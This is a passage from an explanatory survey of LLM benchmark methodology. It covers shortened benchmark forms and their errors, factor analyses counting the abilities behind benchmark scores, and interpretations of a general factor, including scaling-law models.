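Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) raise the most serious objection to short forms in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark and usually 50 items per new model. In one test they split the models at random. In the other, they used full results from only the weakest half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30%. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

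| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|--|--|--|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Average of 100 random items | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 50 random items plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| 50 anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined estimate, 50 items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 50 random items, corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

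When the new models resembled the old ones, a regression on randomly chosen items predicted full benchmark scores better than tinyBenchmarks did with its carefully chosen items. Searching 10,000 subsets of items for the best one barely improved the predictions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the full score matters much more than choosing the items.

For stronger models, the same regression was almost three times as far off as a plain average of random items. It probably underestimated them, since this type of regression pulls its predictions towards the scores of the models it was fitted to. Even with 200 items, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. The tinyBenchmarks estimate remained much more accurate than the regression but lost its advantage over the plain average.

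The *corrected average* in the last row was the only method that beat the random average in both tests. It predicts the new model's result on each item from the old models' results and uses the predictions to check whether the sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model gets 60% of 50 random items right, and the predictions average 60% on those items but 56% on the other 950. The sample was probably a little easy, so the method lowers the estimate to 56.2%. If the predictions are useless, the correction is close to random noise around zero and adds little error.

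Zhang and colleagues also say that averaging scores on twice as many randomly chosen items beats every method, even for similar models. This is correct for stronger models, but their own average results don't support it for similar ones, where regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9, against 3.3 for averaging 100 random items.

Their second test is harsher than most real uses, because the methods had no data from any model in the top half, whereas a new frontier model is usually only somewhat better than the previous best. This difference may explain why Maia Polo and colleagues saw little harm from testing on newer models, many of which were no stronger than the older ones. But Zhang and colleagues found more generally that, for almost every method except the plain average, errors grew as a new model's right and wrong answers became less like those of earlier models.

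None of the 11 methods was adaptive, but adaptive tests have a related weakness, as Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge. If no calibration model passed an item, the fit can't determine whether it is slightly or vastly harder than the other items that none of them passed. A model better than all the calibration models will quickly reach those items, and the test can't measure it precisely until someone refits the item values with stronger models.

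### Replies from 2026

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, dispute the claim that choosing items hardly matters. Their method starts with the item whose results are most informative about the full score, then adds items that are closely related to that score but overlap little with those already chosen. A regression on the chosen items and pairs of them predicts the full score. With 30 past models and 5% of the items, the method had smaller errors and ranked models better than Zhang and colleagues' regressions on random subsets. It did not do well with very few past models.

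Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough*, side more with the critics. On 44 text benchmarks, the average score on a random sample of items was off by 3.5 points, compared with 3.7 for tinyBenchmarks, averaged over samples of 2% to 50% of the items. When they built the short versions using older models and tested them on newer ones, the errors were 2.0 and 2.3 points respectively. But in the main tests, each method had results from only five past models, far too few to fit an IRT model properly. Methods that learn from past results improved when they had data from more models.

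Ling and colleagues also explain why a random sample occasionally goes badly wrong. AI models tend to fail the same items, so if a sample happens to be easy, nearly every model's score comes out too high. The standard deviation of this shared error is roughly

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) / √k

when the sample is a small part of the benchmark. Here k is the number of sampled items, M the number of models, σ the standard deviation of one model's item scores and ρ the average correlation between models. For 100 items, models scoring around 60% and a correlation of 0.4, it is about 3.1 points, and testing more models will not bring it much lower.

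The proposed remedy, BestRand, draws a random pool four times the size of the final sample and runs five existing models on it. It then draws 128 candidate samples from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This reduced the average error on the text benchmarks to 2.9 points and the error on newer models to 1.7 points. It seems a sensible compromise, because BestRand uses the existing models only to reject unrepresentative samples and still estimates scores with a plain average.

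*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) takes a different approach, which helps when the old records are incomplete. It predicts scores from the content of earlier models' stored responses, even if those models answered different questions.

### What a short form loses

A short form that reproduces the total score may not preserve other results, such as subject scores. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 100-item version averages fewer than two items per subject, too few to show that a model is weak in law. Sampling the same number of items from every subject keeps the total balanced but doesn't make the subject scores usable.

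Choosing items because they agree with the other items can do more damage. Hofmann and colleagues first tried fitting one ability across all six benchmarks. Amber-6.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell during training, but its estimated ability rose, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They went back to a separate scale for each benchmark.

A shortened benchmark can also miss rare failures. If a model fails 1% of a benchmark's items in some dangerous or bizarre way, a random sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Choosing items by their statistics can make this worse, because procedures like metabench's discard items that almost every model passes, and a safety tester may be looking for a failure on one of those.

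A short public form is also easier to train on, deliberately or not. If a model learns the answers to ten leaked items it would otherwise have failed, its score rises by 0.07 points on all 14,042 MMLU items, but by 10 points on a 100-item form with equal weights. Kipnis and colleagues made a second version of metabench, with no items in common with the first, for people who test a model repeatedly. A large gap between a model's scores on the two versions would be a warning sign that it had trained on one of them. Adaptive tests use more items overall, but models of similar ability still get many of the same ones, and Fluid Benchmarking always starts with the same item.

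### When to use a random sample

A random sample is better when few past models have item-level results, or when the new model is likely to be stronger than those models or very different from them. Its error is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on how closely the new model resembles the old ones. For a model scoring around 70%, about 900 random items give a 95% margin of error of ±3 percentage points. If suitable past results exist, the corrected average or BestRand can reduce the error with little risk.

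Every model in a comparison should get the same sample of items, so that the shared error mostly cancels. With 100 items, scores around 60% and a correlation of 0.4 between two models' item scores, the standard error of the difference between the models is 5.4 points on a common sample and 6.9 on separate ones. A tester who worries about items leaking can draw a new sample for each round and rerun all the models on it.

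Curated and adaptive forms make more sense for frequent checks on familiar kinds of models, such as successive checkpoints of one training run, where the budget may cover only 50 items. Occasional runs on the full benchmark will show whether the short form's results still match the full benchmark's.

A random sample of items can be enough when a study isn't meant to rank models. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) measured how limits on computing resources affect small models' speed, memory and energy use. Running every item under every condition would have taken an estimated 200 days. Fixed random samples, including 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, cut this to about seven days. A sample of 200 leaves a standard error of about three percentage points on a score of 70%, which hardly matters for measuring energy use. The study still ran all 164 items of HumanEval, because sampling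 such a small benchmark would have saved little time.

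## Counting the abilities a set of benchmarks measures

Benchmarks overlap, as items do. If models that do well on mathematics problems also do well on programming tasks, a leaderboard with a column for each may be measuring much the same ability twice. Researchers who have counted the separate abilities behind sets of benchmarks have found between one and eight. Much of the disagreement comes from choices they made in their analyses.

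The analysis starts with the correlation matrix, which holds the correlation between each pair of benchmarks across the models. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank (Spearman) correlation compares only the order of the models, so it suits benchmarks whose scores level off near 0% or 100%.

The analyst also has to deal with missing scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) kept models with at least eight scores and estimated their missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data. Scores estimated this way follow patterns already in the data, so they can make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

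### Principal components and factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the benchmark scores with weighted sums of those scores, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across the models, the second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Analysts usually rescale each benchmark's scores to a variance of 1, so K benchmarks have a total variance of K. The variance of a component is its *eigenvalue*.

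Suppose every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, where r is positive. The benchmarks are then interchangeable, so the first component weights them equally. The squared weights must sum to 1, which makes each weight 1/√K. The variance of the weighted sum is

(1/K) × (K + K(K − 1)r) = 1 + (K − 1)r

and its share of the total is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With five benchmarks and r = 0.82, the first component's share is 4.28/5, or 86%. The other four components each have an eigenvalue of 0.18. With many benchmarks the share approaches r, so reporting that the first component explains 86% of the variance adds little to reporting the average correlation. If the correlations differ, putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the share, because the formula then gives the share for equal weights, and the first component uses the weights that make the share as large as possible.

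Exploratory factor analysis starts from a different assumption. It splits each benchmark's score into a part that depends on shared factors and a part unique to that benchmark, which includes measurement error. In matrix form, for uncorrelated factors,

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where R is the correlation matrix, Λ holds the loadings and Ψ holds the unique variances on its diagonal. The sum of a benchmark's squared loadings is its *communality*, the share of its variance that the factors explain. PCA has no term for unique variance. As Kearns points out, that amounts to assuming that no benchmark has errors of its own, for example from an odd answer format, so such errors end up in the components.

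In the example with five benchmarks, factor analysis gives one factor with a loading of √0.82, or 0.91, on each. The factor explains 82% of the total variance and 100% of the variance the benchmarks share. An analyst could therefore report 86%, 82% or 100% for the same scores. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024), which tested models on eight Danish tasks, seems to contain a similar discrepancy. It reports 75% of the variance for the first principal component and 93% for the first factor. The second factor accounts for the remaining 7%, which suggests that the factor percentages are shares of common variance only.

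### How many factors to keep

The oldest rule keeps every component whose eigenvalue is above 1, on the grounds that a component should explain more variance than a single benchmark does. It is easy to apply but often keeps too many components, because even unrelated scores correlate a little by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1. Random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1, the largest around 3.3. Real data usually have a strong first component, which leaves less variance for the others, but the rule still doesn't account for sample size.

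Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for eigenvalues that are large by chance. The analyst generates many random matrices with the same numbers of models and benchmarks, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps a component of the real data only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding random one. For 156 models and ten benchmarks, the largest random eigenvalue would be about 1.5.

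Holm and colleagues applied both rules to five leaderboards. The rules agreed on three and disagreed on two:

| Leaderboard | Models | Tests | Eigenvalue above 1 | Parallel analysis |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Danoliterate | 83 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, all languages | 199 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite | 90 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

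On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the second factor explained only 3% of the variance. With thousands of models, chance correlations are tiny, so parallel analysis can keep factors that are real but too small to matter. Near-copies of models make this worse, because parallel analysis treats all 2,859 rows as separate models.

### Rotation and naming

Once the number of factors is fixed, the loadings are still not unique. The analyst can rotate the factors, which means replacing them with new combinations of themselves, without changing any of the correlations they predict. This invented example has two mathematics and two programming benchmarks:

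| | Unrotated factor 1 | Unrotated factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Each mathematics benchmark | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Each programming benchmark | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Share of total variance | 64% | 16% | 40% | 40% |

Both versions predict a correlation of 0.80 between benchmarks on the same subject and 0.48 between benchmarks on different subjects. The unrotated version looks like a dominant general ability with a small contrast between subjects, while the rotated one looks like two equally important abilities. An *oblique* rotation, which lets the factors correlate, would give each benchmark a loading of 0.89 on its own subject's factor and zero on the other, with a correlation of 0.6 between the factors. All three descriptions fit the data equally well. Analysts usually prefer a rotation that gives each benchmark one high loading and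 several low ones, because the factors are then easier to name.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. It chose three factors by the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. After an oblique rotation, the factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and the paper concluded that the models' capabilities are "not monolithic". But the tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above the first principal component would explain at least 58% of the variance. An analyst who looked only at that component could have reported a strong general factor from the same data.

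Burnell and colleagues named their factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning after seeing which tasks loaded most strongly on each. Language modelling is the clearest, since its four main tasks all measure how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text. The reasoning factor is less clear. Its highest loadings came from TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias, followed by the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. A test of detecting toxic comments also loaded at 0.83, while two tasks designed to test deduction loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28.

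The models' scores on this factor are a bigger concern. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci scored 3.58 and 3.11, the next model scored 1.04, and most of the others scored slightly below zero. The two davinci models account for nearly 80% of the variation in reasoning scores. The factor may therefore mostly separate those two from the other models, and any task on which they did unusually well would load on it. A second, Bayesian analysis also found three factors, but it used the same 29 models. Burnell and colleagues describe the model fit as somewhat poor and call for a larger sample.

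### From one factor to eight

Later studies with more models usually found a dominant general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on ten current benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. In a one-factor model, the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench this is about 0.87, although one tests science and the other programming.

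Ilić and Gignac (2024) began with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They removed near-copies, partly by comparing the models' names, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests, most of them built from MMLU subjects, all correlated positively with each other, and the average correlation was 0.73.

The researchers expected a general factor above four group factors borrowed from a theory of human intelligence, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly and a two-factor model still did not fit well enough. They settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and let three pairs of very similar tests correlate beyond what the factors predicted. In this version, the general factor explained 66% of the variance. The positive correlations between tests are solid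 evidence of a large shared component. The second factor is more tentative, because the researchers adjusted the model after seeing how earlier versions failed.

Kearns found more factors in a narrower set of tests, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Parallel analysis kept five factors. In the most conventional factor model Kearns fitted, the first factor explained 72% of the common variance, the second 16%, and the other three together 12%.

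*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest count, with eight factors from 60 models run on 44 tasks. It chose that number using the eigenvalue rule together with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Two language models proposed names for the factors from summaries of the tasks that loaded most strongly. Some factors have solid support, such as the one for reading long documents, on which eight tasks load at about 0.8 or more. But the highest loading on the factor named "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so it shares only 14% of its variance with its most closely related task.

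Maimon and colleagues found that removing any one task barely moved the eight factors, and that dropping 30% of the models at random moved them only slightly. Keeping six or seven factors instead merged some of the eight. These results show that the solution is stable for these tasks and this population of models, though random subsets will usually still contain relatives of the models left out. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Chatbot Arena ratings, lower than the correlation of about 0.86 for a simple average of the task scores.

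Epoch AI ran PCA on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance, and the benchmarks that counted most in it all had positive weights. The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests in which models operate computers or do office work, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The analyst first described it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics, while a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

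| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components kept | Largest one |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of total variance, after rotation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% of total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total variance |
| Holm and colleagues | 83 | 8 | 1 | 93%, apparently of common variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of common variance |
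| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Not comparable |
| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores each | From a set of 39 | 1, perhaps 2 | About half of total variance |

### Why the counts differ

The retention rule and the rotation explain part of the spread, and so does the range of models in the sample. A sample that runs from very weak to very strong models will show high correlations, because the strong models score higher on almost every benchmark. For example, five benchmarks might correlate at 0.82 with one another across such a sample. If an analyst keeps only a group of models whose general ability has half the standard deviation, and the benchmarks' unique variances stay the same, the correlation drops to 0.53. The first component's share of the variance falls from 86% to 63%, and both figures are correct for the group of models they describe.

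The choice of benchmarks matters just as much, since a factor can appear only if several tests depend on it. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because HELM included four tasks that depend on that ability. The ten benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' factor analysis included no similar tasks and no image tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models visual puzzles that involve completing a pattern. Scores on these correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this doesn't establish a separate visual ability. It does show that finding a single factor in ten mostly text-based tests provides little evidence about abilities those tests don't measure. Conversely, including several versions of one test can add a factor that reflects only their shared format.

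Saturation can create an extra factor even when the models differ in only one ability. Suppose seven models have abilities of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. They take three easy tests with difficulty −2 and three hard ones with difficulty 2, all following the 2PL with a discrimination of 2 and no noise. The easy tests separate the weak models but give the four strongest almost identical scores, and the hard tests do the reverse. Tests of the same difficulty correlate perfectly, but an easy test and a hard one correlate at only 0.46. The first two eigenvalues are 4.4 and 1.6, so the eigenvalue rule keeps two factors, which an analyst might well mistake for separate abilities such as "basic knowledge" and "advanced reasoning".

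A similar effect may have contributed to the reasoning factor in Burnell and colleagues' study, because mathematics problems were very hard for most models of that period. Rank correlations would remove the problem in the invented example, where no two models tie exactly. They help less with real data, because sampling noise determines the order of models with nearly equal scores. Epoch AI's analyst used another partial remedy, a logit transformation, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It is also worth looking at scatter plots for a few pairs of benchmarks, because a correlation coefficient doesn't show whether the relationship is curved.

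### When two benchmarks rank models alike

A high correlation between two benchmarks, say 0.9, suggests that one is unnecessary and that running both wastes money. But developers also use high correlations to validate new benchmarks. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, describe how developers do this by showing that a new benchmark agrees with established ones.

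Benchmarks often rank models similarly, but their agreement is far from complete. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders about 23% of the time. Some of Epoch AI's correlations are based on as few as five models scored on both benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated tests would have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 or at most -0.9 about 8% of the time.

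Perlitz and colleagues examined more than 40 benchmarks and found that overlooked choices of method can change the apparent agreement considerably. One such choice is which models to compare. In this invented example, ten models take two tests:

| Rank on test 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Rank on test 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

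The rank correlation is 0.76 across all ten models but −0.30 among the top five. The tests agree about which models belong in the top half but not about which of those is best, which is usually what matters to someone choosing a model for serious work. In a real example from Epoch AI, results for METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI agents can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024. Other things being equal, METR's time horizons will correlate more strongly with other benchmarks that cover a similarly long period.

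Anyone reporting an agreement statistic should therefore list the models used to compute it, and ideally give a second figure for models close in ability. Perlitz and colleagues released a software package, BenchBench, to make such comparisons more consistent. Another version of their paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, warns that the lack of standard procedures can lead to invalid conclusions.

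Low agreement between a new benchmark and the others is also ambiguous. The new benchmark may measure something new, or it may have few items and a noisy marking rule. To tell which, researchers can check whether its results repeat, for instance by splitting its items into random halves and correlating the models' scores on the two halves. If the halves correlate strongly with each other but weakly with other benchmarks, the new benchmark measures something the others don't, though that could still be a quirk of its format.

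Maimon and colleagues combined several signs of redundancy instead of relying on pairwise correlations alone. They checked whether the other tasks could predict a task's scores, whether the existing factors could reproduce them, and whether removing the task changed the factors. Sentiment tests and HellaSwag were redundant by these measures, while GPQA and TruthfulQA were among the tasks that added the most. They counted it as a sign of redundancy if a regression on other tasks explained more than 80% of the variance in a task's scores. This result needs careful interpretation because there are only 60 models. If the regression uses all 43 other tasks, it would explain about 73% of the variance even in purely random scores. Testing its predictions on models left out of the regression would avoid this problem.

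### Why redundancy can be temporary

Two benchmarks correlate because the models tested so far tend to be good at both or bad at both, though the tasks may have little in common. If new training methods improve only one of the two abilities, the correlation will fall, and an analyst who dropped the second benchmark won't notice.

Burnell and colleagues' data contain a possible example. Larger models scored higher on all three factors, but models trained to follow instructions scored higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). In a sample without such models, scores on the two kinds of test would probably have been more strongly correlated. Epoch AI's second component may be a more recent example, since Anthropic put much of its effort into agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

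A redundant benchmark can also help check the one that replaced it. If a model's score jumps on a widely used benchmark but not on a neglected one whose scores used to correlate closely with it, the developer may have trained on the widely used benchmark's questions. The harder of two redundant benchmarks will remain useful for longer, because it saturates later.

Instead of running a redundant benchmark in full, testers can run a random sample of its items on each new generation of models. If the results stop matching those of the benchmark they kept, testers can go back to running every item.

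## Deciding what the general factor stands for

A general factor summarises correlations, and several quite different causes can produce the same correlations. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare two ways of reading such a factor in human test scores. It may be like temperature, a real quantity that makes thermometer readings rise and fall together, or like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause any of them to do well. Either kind of factor can rank AI models, but the two have different implications for a new training method or a task that no benchmark covers yet.

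### Five explanations

Spearman's explanation, applied to AI, is that models differ in one underlying ability that every benchmark draws on. A simpler explanation is size, since models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to do better at almost everything. A third is general progress, because newer models beat older ones on most tests.

The fourth explanation is shared training data. Developers train most models on much the same internet text. This explanation requires models to absorb different amounts of that text, because text they had all fully absorbed couldn't explain why some score higher than others. A model that has absorbed more will know more law and more chemistry, even if nothing inside it connects the two subjects.

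The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the fifth in 1916, as an alternative to Spearman's. Suppose there are N independent skills, each varying equally among models, and a benchmark score is the sum of the skills the benchmark uses. If one benchmark uses a random share p of the skills and another uses a share q, they have about Npq skills in common. Their correlation is then

Npq / √(Np × Nq) = √(pq)

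If one benchmark uses a proportion p of the skills and another uses q, a one-factor model with loadings of √p and √q reproduces the correlation between them. For example, benchmarks that use 81% and 49% of the skills would correlate at 0.63, and factor analysis would give them loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 on a single ability that doesn't exist.

*Measuring mental capacity* (2013) calls Spearman's and Thomson's models "statistically indistinguishable", although they give very different accounts of how the brain works. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a third model, in which abilities help one another to grow. If every ability helps every other equally, this model gives the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Tredoux (2025) thinks the old dispute was overblown, because Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. That seems partly right, because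 when benchmarks use most of the skills, the number of skills an AI model has is itself a kind of general ability. But Spearman's and Thomson's models still differ on what happens when someone improves just one skill.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, suggests a test that doesn't rely on correlations. If one factor explains everything except noise, the AI models' expected scores must lie along a straight line, while Thomson's model allows them to fall anywhere. Benchmarks with thousands of items have little sampling noise, which would help, but each benchmark's own quirks would also push scores off the line.

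Some benchmarks clearly cover the same material. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) attributes the correlation between MMLU and GSM8K to the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. It found a general factor across its benchmarks, as well as correlations linked to subject matter that this factor did not explain.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Among models of one size and period | After a change in training |
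|--|--|--|
| One ability | Scores still correlate | Raising the ability raises every benchmark, in proportion to its loading |
| Model size | Correlations mostly disappear at a fixed size | New data at a fixed size doesn't raise all the benchmarks together |
| Progress over time | Correlations mostly disappear within a period | None, because the date only stands in for whatever changed |
| Shared training data | Correlations persist if models absorbed different amounts | Removing a subject's text lowers the benchmarks that need it |
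| Overlapping skills | Correlations persist, most strongly where benchmarks share the most skills | Practice on a skill raises only the benchmarks that use it |

More than one can be true. Size might be the main cause of a real general ability, for instance.

### How date and size inflate correlations

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.3 among models from the same period, and each has a variance of 1 within the period. Progress between periods adds 3 to each variance. If it raises both benchmarks together, it also adds 3 to their covariance, so the correlation across all periods is

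(0.3 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.825

With five such benchmarks, the first principal component explains 44% of the variance within a period and 86% when the periods are pooled. Even if the benchmarks were unrelated within each period, they would correlate at 0.75 in the pooled data. Mixing small and large models has the same effect.

Analysts can adjust for this by predicting each score from release date or size and analysing the residuals. Any correlation that remains must come from something besides the variable they removed. A correlation that disappears is harder to interpret, because if larger or newer models have more of a real ability, the adjustment also removes part of that ability's effect on the scores.

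Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, covering 2019 to 2025. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of competition problems. The first component explained 90% of the variance in these scores. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time, the first component still explained 77%, and all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71. Progress over time had inflated the general factor, but it doesn't seem to have created it. (If progress was faster in some years than in others, a straight line would have left some of it in.)

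*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used newer models, from a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The main analysis covered 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting, each with scores on 12 benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor both before and after adjusting for release date. Zhu also extracted three factors to see how dominant the first one was. Date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor, and adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so its real size is very uncertain. The drop was 24.1 points when Zhu kept one row per base model.

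Adjusting for size is harder, because developers of leading commercial models rarely publish it. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, lacked parameter counts for 41 of its 83 models. Among the open models, total size predicted creativity about as well as Artificial Analysis's general index, whose rank correlation with the creativity score was 0.77. Zhu had training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, for 58 models. For these models, adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap because later models are also larger. The smaller drop after adjusting for both may also mean that the first factor's share is too unstable a measure for such a small sample.

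### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked around early 2024 and then declined as developers began to specialise. The evidence comes from four benchmarks (the main five without GPQA Diamond), analysed separately in each period:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|--|--|--|--|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
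| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is almost no evidence of whether the factor weakened, survived or vanished, because the 64% figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so three components share all the variance. Even if the scores were random and the benchmarks unrelated, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges in the appendix that parallel analysis is impossible for this period and treats the apparent second factor as a descriptive observation.

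Without the last period, the fall is smaller, from 92% to 80%. On the five-benchmark set, it is from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer says that progress over time can't explain the fall because there is almost no trend within six months, but the earlier period lasted 13 months. Estimates from seven models are also very imprecise. A correlation of 0.73, for example, has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so some benchmarks may have correlated less because models were nearing the maximum score. The general factor may have weakened somewhat, but these data can't establish that it did.

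Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor by removing the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes the negative correlations as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever the models are like.

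The residual correlations are more informative. MATH correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. But the tests in the first pair are also harder than those in the second, and saturation alone can make tests of similar difficulty group together.

### Observational scaling laws

Scaling laws predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Researchers traditionally fit them to a few models of different sizes from the same family, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used public benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%.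 They took these three component scores, S, as a model's capabilities and linked them to training compute, C, and to accuracy on some other task, Y:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

log(Y / (1 − Y)) ≈ β·S + α

Each model family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability, while each task's β and α are the same for all families. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text), so it reflects the amount of training data as well as model size.

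Within families, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component. To test the second equation, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the results of the other 30. On tasks that earlier researchers thought large models mastered suddenly and unpredictably, the component scores predicted results much better than compute did. In a separate test on agent benchmarks, weaker models' results were enough to predict GPT-4's performance accurately.

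Within a model family, the first component is almost a measure of compute. Across families, it also reflects other differences, because two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models of very different ability. This is evidence that the general factor isn't only scale, but it doesn't show whether the rest is one ability or many overlapping skills.

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) object that this approach is hard to interpret and prone to poor predictions because it uses separate scaling coefficients for each family and benchmark. In their version, size and training tokens have the same effects in every family, but each family has its own starting level on four skills. They fitted it to 285 models from 170 families. After allowing for size and tokens, families that were strong on BIG-Bench Hard also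 tended to be strong on MATH and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (both correlations were above 0.5). Either better training data or a shared ability could explain this. Cai and colleagues counted the base and fine-tuned versions of a model as separate families, so there were fewer than 170 independent cases.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns argues that both factor analysis and observational scaling laws mistake size for ability, and proposes a model that keeps them apart. Ordinary factor analysis assumes

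B = LF + E

where B holds the benchmark scores, F the models' latent abilities, L the loadings and E the errors specific to each benchmark. The structured capabilities model adds an equation for one AI model's abilities, f:

f = w log n + ε

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly size affects each ability, and ε is the part that size doesn't explain. Kearns also transformed the scores to undo their flattening near the chance rate, c, and near 100%. Apart from a shift and a change of unit for each task, the transformed score is

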